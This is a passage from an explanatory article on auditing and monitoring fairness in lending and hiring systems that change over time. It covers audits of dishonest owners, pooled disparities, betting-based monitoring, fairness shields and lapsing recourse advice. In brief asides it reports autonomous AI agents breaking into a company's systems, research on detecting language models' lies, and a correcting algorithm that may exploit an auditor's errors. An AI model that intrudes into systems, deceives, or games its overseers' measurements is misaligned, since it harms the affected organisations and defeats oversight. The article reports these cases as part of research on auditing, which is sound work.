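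The guarantee depends on the owner honestly disclosing which models it might adopt. Ajarra and Basu prove that auditing is impossible if this class of models is broad enough to fit any pattern of decisions. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. A fall in one group's base rate can widen the selection-rate gap even if the owner doesn't update the model.

An approved update may also be unfair by a different measure. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a lottery that approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The selection-rate gap would still be 12 points, so the lottery would belong to the prospect class. But good risks would have a 56% chance of approval in group A and 44% in group B, so the true-positive-rate gap would grow from zero to 12 points. The framework can use other measures, but the auditor has to choose one before approving any updates.

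### When the owner behaves differently under audit

All these calculations assume that the auditor sees the decisions applicants receive. A dishonest lender could run a fairer model whenever it recognised an auditor's request, or report the decision on a different application from the one the auditor submitted.

Whether an auditor needs to see inside a model depends on whether the owner is honest. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. In the first test, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small models whose outputs were honest. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest auditors. Access to the models' internal calculations reduced it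 by 1 to 3 points. The gap is calculated from outputs alone, so an auditor with enough honest outputs needs little else.

In the second test, the owner sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input that produced the opposite decision. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers were no better than guessing at telling false answers from honest ones (AUC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the model's scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to all its internal layers added about another 0.11. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

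These models used only five invented features, and a cleverer auditor might do better with the same access. But a real auditor, unlike the simulated ones, can't know how an owner will cheat. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise language models' lies, the detectors reached an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a model owner who watches the auditor's current estimate and falsifies answers to hide a disparity between groups. The auditor asks how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another, and does not try to reconstruct the model. This protects trade secrets, since several different models usually fit the answers. The auditor can still estimate the disparity if the chance that an answer is false stays below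 one half. An owner who lies more than half the time can escape detection. The more the owner keeps secret, the less reliable the audit becomes.

An auditor can also compare the owner's answers with the decisions that real applicants received, but this requires good records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list incomplete documentation and missing system logs among the main obstacles to auditing AI. For a changing system, the logs also have to record which version made each decision, and the owner has to keep the old versions. Otherwise, nobody can carry out a comparison like Ceross and Zhu's. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders tend to distrust audits by a company's own staff, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

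External auditors often work under tight restrictions. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation concerned security, but a fairness auditor with so little access could not have ruled out false answers.

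### Disparities that pooled figures concealed

An honest owner can also obtain a misleading result by combining decisions that belong apart. Suppose the invented lender adopts the alternative model described earlier, which meets the American four-fifths benchmark overall. But half of each group wants a mortgage and half wants a car loan:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Lower rate divided by higher |
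|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Car loans | 220 of 500 (44%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 0.79 |
| All loans | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.92 |

Both kinds of loan fall below the benchmark, in opposite directions, and the pooled figures hide this.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real decisions. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen job applicants by their performance in online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to recognise people who play like the client's current employees. The model recommends some applicants, and employers are likely to reject the rest before anyone looks at them. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746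 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

When the researchers pooled all positions, every racial group met the four-fifths benchmark. They then tested each position separately, which is how American guidelines define the benchmark. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group fell below the benchmark and the difference was statistically significant after they corrected for the large number of tests.

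| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants for about one position in ten, but those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed the first stage.

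Pymetrics had published its own analysis of many groups' selection rates and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. That analysis pooled all employers and positions, and Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled their data that way. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet such a constraint on its developer's data and still have an adverse impact among the people who later apply. Harver, which owns pymetrics, tells clients in *Understanding Your Assessment* that pymetrics undergoes an annual independent bias audit, as New York City law requires. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver did not reply to a request for comment on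 that study.

Testing each position separately makes the samples much smaller. Bommasani and colleagues required at least 30 applicants per position who had stated their race, and about 60% of applicants had no race on record. This left fewer than half of the 1,746 positions to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. With only 30 people, a test can detect only a large disparity. Suppose 30 Black and 300 white people apply for a job, and the model recommends 40% of the Black applicants and 58% of the white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.69, but the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers therefore expect they missed some adverse impact.

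The findings are also limited because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could compare selection rates but not true-positive rates. Adverse impact can prompt a legal investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The data come from one company with an unusual method, and models that screen CVs may behave differently.

The records also show the scale of the pattern mentioned earlier, in which one vendor's algorithms reject some repeat applicants from every job they apply for more often than expected. An audit of one employer would have missed it. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, and among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. To learn whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants. Every applicant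 received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of jobs, an applicant had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues could do this work because pymetrics agreed to share its data. Under the agreement, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not block its publication. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

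Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive that the results surprised her because she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. She thinks buyers tend to accept a vendor's audit at face value. She advises employers to find out whom the algorithm screens out for each position, and ideally to let some applicants through the first stage at random to see how they do. She recommends repeating this regularly, because the work itself may change faster than the algorithm.

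## Monitoring fairness while a system is in use

Testing a system regularly, as Bana advises employers to do, raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a lender approves two groups at the same rate and tests each week's decisions for a gap at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 93%.

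Pooling all decisions since January lowers the chance of a false alarm, because successive tests then share most of their data. The chance is still about a third within the year, and it approaches certainty if the lender keeps testing. An ordinary test keeps its 5% error rate only if the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand and looks at the result once. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary confidence intervals.

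The lender could instead require stronger evidence at each test by halving the significance level, from 2.5% at the first test to 1.25% at the second, and so on. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, however many tests the lender runs. But by the tenth test the level is 0.005%, so the lender would probably miss a gap that opened late in the year.

Monitoring tools are less developed than tools for one-off checks. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the widely available fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn evaluate a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates its measures for each new batch of live data and sends an alert when a batch's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The same paper proposes adding up small excesses across batches instead. If the allowed gap is 5 points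 and every week shows a gap of 8, no single week may be convincing evidence of a problem, but the total excess reaches 30 points after ten weeks. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets an auditor specify a measure directly, such as the probability of approval given an applicant's group. They built it because they found serious shortcomings in existing monitoring tools when used for fairness.

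### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem of repeated testing by treating an audit as a betting game. An imaginary sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that the system favours one group. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of unfairness.

To apply this to the invented lender, pair each applicant from group A with one from group B. Before each pair of decisions, the sceptic stakes a fraction *λ* of their wealth on group A doing better. If the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 1 + *λ*. If the reverse happens, it is multiplied by 1 − *λ*. If both applicants get the same answer, it stays the same. In symbols,

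new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

When the approval rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely and the sceptic's expected wealth remains one unit. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. With *α* = 0.05, the auditor declares the system unfair when the wealth reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, so the auditor can check the wealth after every decision and stop at any time.

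The invented lender approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The sceptic therefore wins 31.4% of the bets (0.56 × 0.56) and loses 19.4% (0.44 × 0.44). How fast the wealth grows depends on the stake:

| Stake | Typical change in wealth per pair | Pairs needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.95% | about 315 |
| 24% | +1.4% | about 210 |
| 50% | −0.7% | may never get there |

The best stake is about 24%. With 1,000 applicants a year from each group, the lender would have 210 pairs in two and a half months, though by chance the alarm could easily come after 70 pairs or after 400. An ordinary test planned in advance would need about 270 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

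An auditor doesn't know the best stake beforehand, or even which group to bet on. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, never staking more than half the wealth. They use a standard learning method that favours stakes that would have done well so far. Learning takes time, so the alarm comes later than the table suggests. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs before the alarm is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) × log(1/(*α*Δ²)), where Δ is the gap. Small gaps therefore take much longer to detect, and a 6-point gap would need about 835 pairs even with the best stake.

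Few auditors would want an alarm about a gap of half a point, so the test can allow a tolerance. The sceptic then splits the money between two bets, one that group A's advantage exceeds the tolerance and one that group B's does. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting the lender's 12-point gap would take about 750 pairs at the best stake. With a tolerance of 10 points, it would take about 9,100 pairs, or nine years of applications. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) likewise reports ambiguous results when a system is close to the regulatory threshold.

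Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Uncorrected tests sometimes detected unfairness sooner than betting, but only in settings where they also raised false alarms more than half the time. Tests with the halving correction were usually slower than betting. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting's false alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the corrected tests sometimes exceeded it because they assume the data come from an unchanging source.

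The method can therefore handle retraining and population shifts, but an alarm shows only that a gap existed at some point since monitoring began. If the lender then corrects its model, the auditor has to start a new bet to test the correction. The method may also miss a gap that soon closes.

### What a monitor can know about a changing system

A betting test checks whether a system has been fair so far, but a lender may also want to know how large the gap is now and how large it will become. Cano and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities in their coin-toss model. Suppose the lender's model gives each group B applicant a 50% chance of approval for the first 500 applications, and an update then cuts the chance to 30% for the next 500. Suppose also that the lender happens to approve 410 of the 1,000.

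- The average outcome so far is 41%, which anyone can calculate from the records.
- The average probability so far is 40%.
- The current probability is 30%, which is what matters to the next applicant.

If the system may change in any way, no monitor can give a useful guarantee about the long-run approval rate. In the first section's example, a coin that had always landed tails might keep doing so forever or switch permanently to heads. A range for the long-run share of heads must run from 0% to 100% to cover both cases. More data doesn't help, because the switch can always come later.

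Monitoring becomes possible when the auditor can assume something about how the approval probability changes:

| How the probability changes | What the monitor needs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | Only the outcomes | Past, present and future rates |
| It moves among a fixed set of values | A record of which value applied to each decision | Present rates and rates over a limited future |
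| It moves among a fixed set of values that the monitor can't see | A limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern | The long-run average |
| It shifts by a known amount after each outcome | The size of each shift | The current probability and the average so far |

A monitor that relies on a wrong assumption can give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose a system switches very rarely between approving 90% of applicants and approving 10%, and spends half its time in each state. Its long-run approval rate is 50%. But if a monitor assumes that the approval probability never changes, then after thousands of decisions in the first state it could report a rate close to 90% with a narrow margin of error.

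A margin of error that covers every moment at once is wider than one for a single moment, even in the simplest case, where the probability being estimated does not change. Cano and colleagues give both margins for this case. After 1,000 applicants from one group, at 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single moment and 9.4 for every moment at once. A monitor that always reports the narrower range will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs for ever.

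*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) tests the last kind of monitor in the table on simulated lending. The monitor tracked the gap between two groups' average credit scores, which changed as people repaid or defaulted. It knew how much each repayment or default moved a group's average, but not where the average had started. It subtracted the known changes from each observed score to estimate the starting average, then added them back to estimate the current one. Suppose three applicants have scores of 600, 640 and 620, and their group's average had risen by 0, 2 and 4 points when they applied. The adjusted scores are 600, 638 and 616, which average 618. Adding back the 4-point rise gives an estimated current average of 622.

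The monitor's estimates matched the true gap throughout the simulations, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The estimates also showed that a lender seeking only profit eventually had a smaller gap in credit scores than one enforcing equal opportunity. A second monitor compared the chances of incidents being discovered in two places, when inspectors could not be everywhere and neglected places had more incidents. Each of its updates took 28 microseconds.

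Computing time is therefore no obstacle, but the assumptions are hard to meet. The lending monitor received each repayment result immediately, and only the simulated bank's loans changed anyone's score. Real scores also depend on credit cards and other lenders' loans, so a bank would rarely know the exact effect of its decisions on a group's average score.

### Overriding decisions to keep a gap small

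A lender can also use the running record to change decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) adds a component, called a shield, that receives each applicant's group and the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. The shield keeps the gap within a limit at the end of a set period while overriding as few recommendations as possible.

Suppose the limit is a 10-point gap in approval rates after 100 applications, 50 from each group. The lender has approved 28 people from group A and 22 from group B when the last applicant, from group B, arrives. The model recommends a refusal, which would leave the approval rates at 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points. The shield approves the applicant instead, which raises group B's rate to 46% and reduces the gap to exactly 10 points.

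The software plans its overrides backwards from the end of the period. For the final applicant, it rules out any decision that would push the fairness gap over the limit. For each earlier applicant, it picks the decision with the lowest expected total penalty for overrides from then on. This requires estimates of who will apply and what the model will recommend. If the estimates are wrong, the gap still ends within the limit, but the software may override more decisions than necessary.

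In tests on four standard datasets, models without a shield broke the limit on the selection-rate gap in 44% of cases and the limit on the true-positive-rate gap in 65%, while models with a shield never broke either limit. However, these gaps were measured over periods of only 100 and 75 decisions. Short periods produce large gaps by chance, so a shield corrects chance differences as well as bias. For example, if a model approves half of each group in the long run, the approval rates among 50 people from each group will still differ by more than 10 percentage points over a quarter of the time.

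The loss of accuracy varied widely. With a 10-point limit on the selection-rate gap, the shields lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on most datasets and by 6.5 to 8.7 points on bank-marketing data. With the same limit on the true-positive-rate gap, they lowered it by more than 50 points on German credit data, so fewer than half of the decisions were correct. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the loss is small in most cases.

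Overrides can lose a lender money because a shield has no information about applicants' finances. The invented lender would need about 20 overrides to cut its yearly gap from 12 points to 10. If it picked them at random from group B's refusals, about 17 of the 20 new borrowers would default. Cano and colleagues suggest setting a higher penalty for overriding confident recommendations, which would steer overrides towards borderline applicants, but their experiments penalized all overrides equally.

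Fairness in each period also doesn't guarantee fairness over the whole record. Suppose that in the first quarter a lender approves 72 of 90 applicants from group A and 8 of 10 from group B. In the second quarter, when money is tight, it approves 2 of 10 from A and 18 of 90 from B. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter, but over the half-year the lender has approved 74% of group A and 26% of group B. A shield that accounts for earlier periods can prevent this. In tests over ten periods of 50 decisions, such a shield kept the selection-rate gap within the limit in every run, compared with 96% of runs for a shield that started over each period.

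### Nudging instead of forcing

A shield that acts only at the limit switches abruptly from doing nothing to overriding the decision. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces this abrupt switch with overrides that become more likely as the record becomes less fair. Suppose two companies pay equally for space on a website, so each should get half the adverts. If one company's share is *x*, the shield might override a choice that favours the company already ahead with probability 4(*x* − ½)². The probability is 4% when the company ahead has 60% of the adverts, 36% when it has 80%, and 100% when it has all of them.

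This kind of shield can keep the share within a wide range in the short term and bring it into a narrower one in the long term. If the underlying system changes in unknown ways, no monitor can forecast the long-run share, and no shield that leaves the system any real influence can guarantee a particular one. The shield can still guarantee a range. With the formula above, a company's long-run share will stay between 25% and 75%, whatever the system does. At a share of 25%, the shield overrides a quarter of the choices against that company, so the company gets at least a quarter of the adverts even if the system never chooses it.

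On standard data about income, credit and reoffending, these shields overrode an average of 25 decisions in 500 and ended with a selection-rate gap of 2.6 points. The 2024 shield that accounts for earlier periods overrode only 6, but ended with a gap of 7.2 points because it tended to let the gap stay near its limit.

The main objection to shields is that they treat people differently according to when they apply. Suppose two people in group B have identical finances, and the model recommends refusing both. The lender refuses the first in March, when the gap is small, but approves the second in December because the gap has reached its limit. Gupta and Kamble's fairness-across-time forbids this. Their weaker rule, fairness-in-hindsight, allows it because the later applicant does better. But a shield can also close a gap by refusing people in group A whom the lender would have approved a month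 earlier, which breaks both rules.

Gradual overrides weaken the objection but do not remove it. People who apply when the gap is similar have similar chances, but an applicant's chance under a shield still depends on how the lender has treated other people, whereas the lotteries described earlier gave people chances that matched the strength of their claims. Cano and colleagues (2025) mention a gentler option, adjusting each group's approval threshold. The extra loans would then go to the strongest applicants who would otherwise be refused, although the threshold would still depend on the date. Both methods use group membership to make decisions, which the law may restrict.

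### The Fair Game

A shield corrects decisions after the model has made them, and its designers choose the fairness measure in advance. In *The Fair Game*, Basu and Das (2025) propose a feedback loop in which the measure can change as laws and social norms do. An auditor estimates how biased the current model is and passes the estimate to a second algorithm, which corrects the model. The corrected model makes new decisions, society responds, and the auditor measures the bias again. The auditor and the second algorithm would both improve through reinforcement learning. A regulator could adopt a new definition of fairness by changing only what the auditor measures.

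The proposal formally requires the auditor's estimate to stay, with high probability, within a chosen margin of the true bias at every point in time. The correcting algorithm must make the average estimated bias over the whole period as small as possible. Because the auditor can query each new version, it can get more information than a monitor that only observes decisions. Basu and Das cite work suggesting that well-chosen queries could reach an error of 1% with about a hundredth of the data that random queries need.

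Both targets have weaknesses. The average can be low despite a bad month, and the better months don't help applicants who were refused in that one. Because the correcting algorithm is designed to reduce the estimated bias, it may also learn to exploit the auditor's errors, as the algorithms of Valdrighi and colleagues could when a second model filled in missing outcomes.

The Fair Game is still a research programme. Basu and Das list six open problems, including how to audit with little data and how to stop a company from showing the auditor unusually fair decisions. They don't know whether the loop would stabilise, but they conjecture that it would if the fairness measure stayed fixed. If the measure changed, they think the answer would depend on how it changed, because different measures often conflict.

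### Missing groups and late outcomes

Every method in this section requires knowing each applicant's group. In the pymetrics records, about 60% of applicants had no race on file. At that rate, the invented lender would need about 525 applicants from each group to form 210 usable pairs. People who state their group may also differ from those who don't. Privacy law makes the problem harder for outside auditors. According to Basu and Das, audits that use real people's data face stricter legal scrutiny, but those that use synthetic data may carry less weight as evidence.

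A lender can monitor selection rates as soon as it makes decisions, but it must wait for outcomes to monitor error rates. Suppose an update cuts approvals among group B's good risks from 80% to 70%, while group A's rate stays at 80%. A betting test using the best stake would need about 225 pairs of good risks to detect this. Group B supplies 400 good risks a year, so the lender would need almost seven months of applications. If the loans last a year, it would then wait up to another year to learn who had repaid. By then, a lender that retrains every quarter would have replaced its model several times.

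Even this calculation assumes that the lender learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, but the random approvals described earlier would identify only a few of them each year.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* proposes tracking substitute signals until the outcomes are known. The paper recommends methods like betting for continuous monitoring, but the version it tests uses fixed alarm thresholds. Substitute signals can also mislead, as approval rates did in the earlier example of self-employed applicants.

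## What explanations reveal and how long they stay true

Monitoring may show a lender that it has started to treat group B differently, but a rejected applicant still needs to know what went wrong and what to do next. Explanations are meant to provide this information, and most take one of two forms. A feature-importance explanation scores how much each fact in the application raised or lowered the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. Hatherley quotes a well-known example in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. If the applicant can make the change, the explanation offers recourse, meaning steps towards a favourable decision later.

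Suppose the invented lender scores applicants by adding 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 4 for every $1,000 of savings, then subtracting 3 for every $1,000 of debt. It approves anyone with at least 60 points. One applicant earns $30,000, has saved $3,000 and owes $8,000. The average applicant earns $34,000, has saved $4,000 and owes $5,000.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference |
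|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 68 | −8 |
| Savings | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| Debts | −24 | −15 | −9 |
| Total | 48 | 69 | −21 |

The last column is a feature-importance explanation, which shows that debt hurt this applicant most. A counterfactual explanation would be that repaying $4,000 of debt would add the missing 12 points. For complex models, methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate importance scores by altering the facts in an application and recording how the output changes.

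### When the applicant follows the advice

The applicant spends a year repaying $4,000 and applies again. They would score exactly 60 points under the old formula, but the lender has retrained its model during that year, and it now gives 1.8 points for every $1,000 of income instead of 2. The applicant scores 54, and the lender rejects them again. The new formula may well be more accurate, for instance because prices have risen and the same income covers less. Repaying $6,000 would have been enough under both versions.

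In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often advice to rejected people fails once a model is retrained. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it rejected, retrained the same kind of model on changed data, and counted how many people would still be rejected after following the advice. The table shows the results for German credit records, where the second dataset differed only in correcting errors in the first.

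| Share of advice that lapsed | Smallest change | Smallest change using values found in the data | Advice based on a causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 24% | 8% | 13% |
| Random forest | 37% | 35% | 96% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 100% | Not tested |

No type of advice reliably stayed valid, whichever type of model it came from. On American bail records from 1978 and 1980, nearly all the advice from logistic regression lapsed, although the model was about 95% accurate in both years. Advice from boosted trees almost never lapsed on those records, but up to a quarter of it did on the German records.

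Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that advice is more likely to lapse when it requires smaller changes. Suppose people clear a linear model's threshold by margins that follow an exponential distribution with average *c*, and retraining then raises the requirement by *d* points. The share of advice that lapses is 1 − e<sup>−*d*/*c*</sup>. If the requirement rises by 6 points, 70% lapses when the average margin is 5 points and 26% when it is 20. Most methods look for the smallest change that works, so they leave people just above the threshold, where a new version is most likely to reverse the decision.

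### Making advice last

In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) proposed ROAR, which they believed was the first method for finding advice that survives model changes. ROAR searches for advice that would still work after the worst model change within set limits, and they prove a limit on how much more its advice can require of people.

The developers of several such methods tested them against different kinds of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran the same test on all of them. They trained neural networks on four datasets, including one on home-equity credit, and made 1,000 altered versions for each dataset. Some versions had new random seeds or resampled training data, and others had a different network structure or slightly altered parameters. The table shows how often a request produced advice that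 worked at first and still worked after the change.

| Method | Lasting advice, home credit | Size of change asked for, compared with ordinary advice | Lasting advice, worst of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 52% | 1 | 52% |
| ROAR (with LIME) | 86% | 1.1 times | 68% |
| APΔS | 94% | 0.8 times | 53% |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 2.1 times | 97% |
| RNCE | 99% | 2.2 times | 98% |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 2.2 times | 99.9% |
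| RobX, strict | 100% | 3.1 times | 100% |

Each kind of change flipped only 1% to 5% of the models' ordinary decisions on average across the four datasets, yet nearly half of the ordinary advice on home credit became invalid. A lender with a low flip rate could therefore still break many of its promises to rejected applicants.

The most dependable methods required at least twice as much change as ordinary advice. RobX checks whether the model also approves slight variations of the suggested profile, and if not, moves the suggestion towards a real person whom the model approves by a comfortable margin. For the invented lender's applicant, a proportional increase would raise the suggested repayment from $4,000 to between $8,800 and $12,600, which is more than the applicant owes. APΔS did well on home credit data while requiring less change than ordinary advice, but it did worse than ordinary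 advice on breast-cancer data. It protects against small adjustments to a model's parameters, and retraining can change a model far more than that. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not check whether real people could make any of the suggested changes.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that controls this trade-off with a single setting, the minimum probability of success, averaged across a group of models, that the suggested profile must reach. The lender would still have to decide how much extra effort to ask of applicants to protect them from updates to its own model.

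Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. If rising rents forced the applicant to spend $1,000 of savings while repaying the debt, they would reach only 56 points under the old formula. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that advice designed to tolerate uncertainty about a person's circumstances can still fail when those circumstances follow a trend. The paper's method bases its advice on the date when the person will reapply. It produced more durable advice in simulations, but it needs a good forecast of the trend.

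Competition is a further problem where places are limited. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 applicants competing for ten loans per round over 50 rounds, with 8 to 12 newcomers each time. Rejected applicants learned how to reach the cut-off, the lowest score that had earned a loan. They defined recourse reliability as the share of people who reached that score and then got a loan. In one set-up, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. When they were at least 50% likely to follow it and nine or more newcomers arrived per round, reliability fell close to zero, because far more than ten people reached the old cut-off. In other set-ups the cut-off fell, so some people had worked harder than they needed to.

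A lender with enough money could guarantee its advice for a year, which would mean approving the applicant with 54 points and bearing the extra risk. Without a guarantee, advice that lapsed at the same rate in both groups would disappoint more people in group B, because the lender rejects 560 people in that group and only 440 in group A.

### Why explaining the new version does not explain the change

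The loan officer who handles the second application may also be puzzled, since the old version would have approved it. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity, the inability of a system's users to say why a new version treats the same input differently from the old one. An explanation of the new version doesn't solve it, as the importance scores for the second application show:

| Difference from the average applicant | Old version | New version |
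|---|---|---|
| Income | −8 | −7.2 |
| Savings | −4 | −4 |
| Debts | +3 | +3 |
| Applicant's total score | 60 | 54 |

The new weight on income is the only reason for the rejection, yet in the scores, income appears to count slightly less against the applicant than before. This is because the scores compare the applicant with the average applicant, who has also lost 6.8 points.

Hatherley considers three remedies. The first is a bi-factual explanation, which compares two decisions that a system actually made. For the points formula, the explanation would be that the new version gives 0.2 fewer points per $1,000 of income, which lowered this applicant's score by 6 points. For a neural network, such an explanation could only approximate the difference, so it might be convincing but wrong. Hatherley notes that researchers have done little to develop such explanations.

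The second remedy is to revise the system's documentation with every update, for example by issuing a card that lists changes in accuracy, training data and known biases. This would help a lender that updates once a year more than one that updates every other day. Such a card also describes the system as a whole, so a loan officer can't tell from a change in overall accuracy why one applicant's result changed.

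The third is to constrain updates to preserve correct behaviour. Developers can measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example of an update that raised accuracy from 80% to 82%, the old version was right about 1,600 people and the new one was wrong about 80 of them, so the score is 95%. Raising the score usually means giving up some of the improvement in accuracy. To calculate it, the lender also needs to know which decisions were correct, and often can't because of selective labels. The overall score can be high even if the new errors fall unfairly on one group. If all 80 people belonged to group B, the score would be 100% for group A and 90% for group B.

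People also change their minds without telling their colleagues. Hatherley replies that colleagues can ask a person for reasons, and that a system's unexplained change can affect far more decisions than one person's.

### Telling users only about changes that matter

Notices about every update would soon overwhelm users. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose telling them only when the system has changed by more than a set amount. The owner chooses measures of how well the system works, such as accuracy, robustness and differences between groups, and records them at release. After each update, the owner calculates the distance between the new measurements and the original ones, and informs users if

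distance(original measurements, new measurements) > threshold.

The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose the lender tracks accuracy, the true-positive-rate gap and group B's approval rate, which start at 80%, 0 points and 44%. After an update they are 82%, 3 points and 41%, so the distance is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. If the threshold is 6, the lender has to inform its staff. The lender always measures changes from the original release, so several small updates can add up to trigger the rule. The rule applies only to changes that leave the system within its approved limits, because larger changes require stronger action.

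Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with a system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but makes it recommend transfers more often for some elderly patients. Doctors would see a short notice about patients over 75 and could click for details, while auditors would get a full record.

The proposal depends on what the owner measures. The lender's three measures would miss an update that only swaps approvals between good risks in the same group, like the one in an earlier example, but adding the flip rate would catch it. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and threshold to each case, and they have not yet tested whether the notices help.

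### How people react when explanations change

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested how changed explanations affect users. American crowd workers made 30 predictions with help from an AI model, which the researchers openly updated halfway through. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, 394 and 412 people judged whether borrowers would default. Each recommendation came with the two facts that had influenced it most. After the update, everyone in an experiment received the same recommendations, but some people saw explanations with the same facts the old version would have given, some saw about half the same facts, and others saw almost entirely different ones.

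People generally noticed large changes, especially if they had understood the original explanations. The changes had no reliable effect on how often people followed the recommendations. In the loan experiments, however, satisfaction with the model rose by 0.38 standard deviations when the explanations switched from facts that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month a borrower opened their first credit account, to relevant ones such as income. It fell by about the same amount when the switch went the other way. Trust moved in the same directions, but the effect was clear only among people who had understood the original explanations.

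Among those people, the ones who perceived a bigger change also tended to believe the model had become more accurate, although nobody received feedback on accuracy. The loan results also suggest that explanations may not make users vigilant. When the model seemed to start relying on irrelevant facts, people liked it less but followed it about as often. The experiments lasted only minutes, though, and a loan officer with years of experience might react differently.

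### Whether explanations expose unfairness

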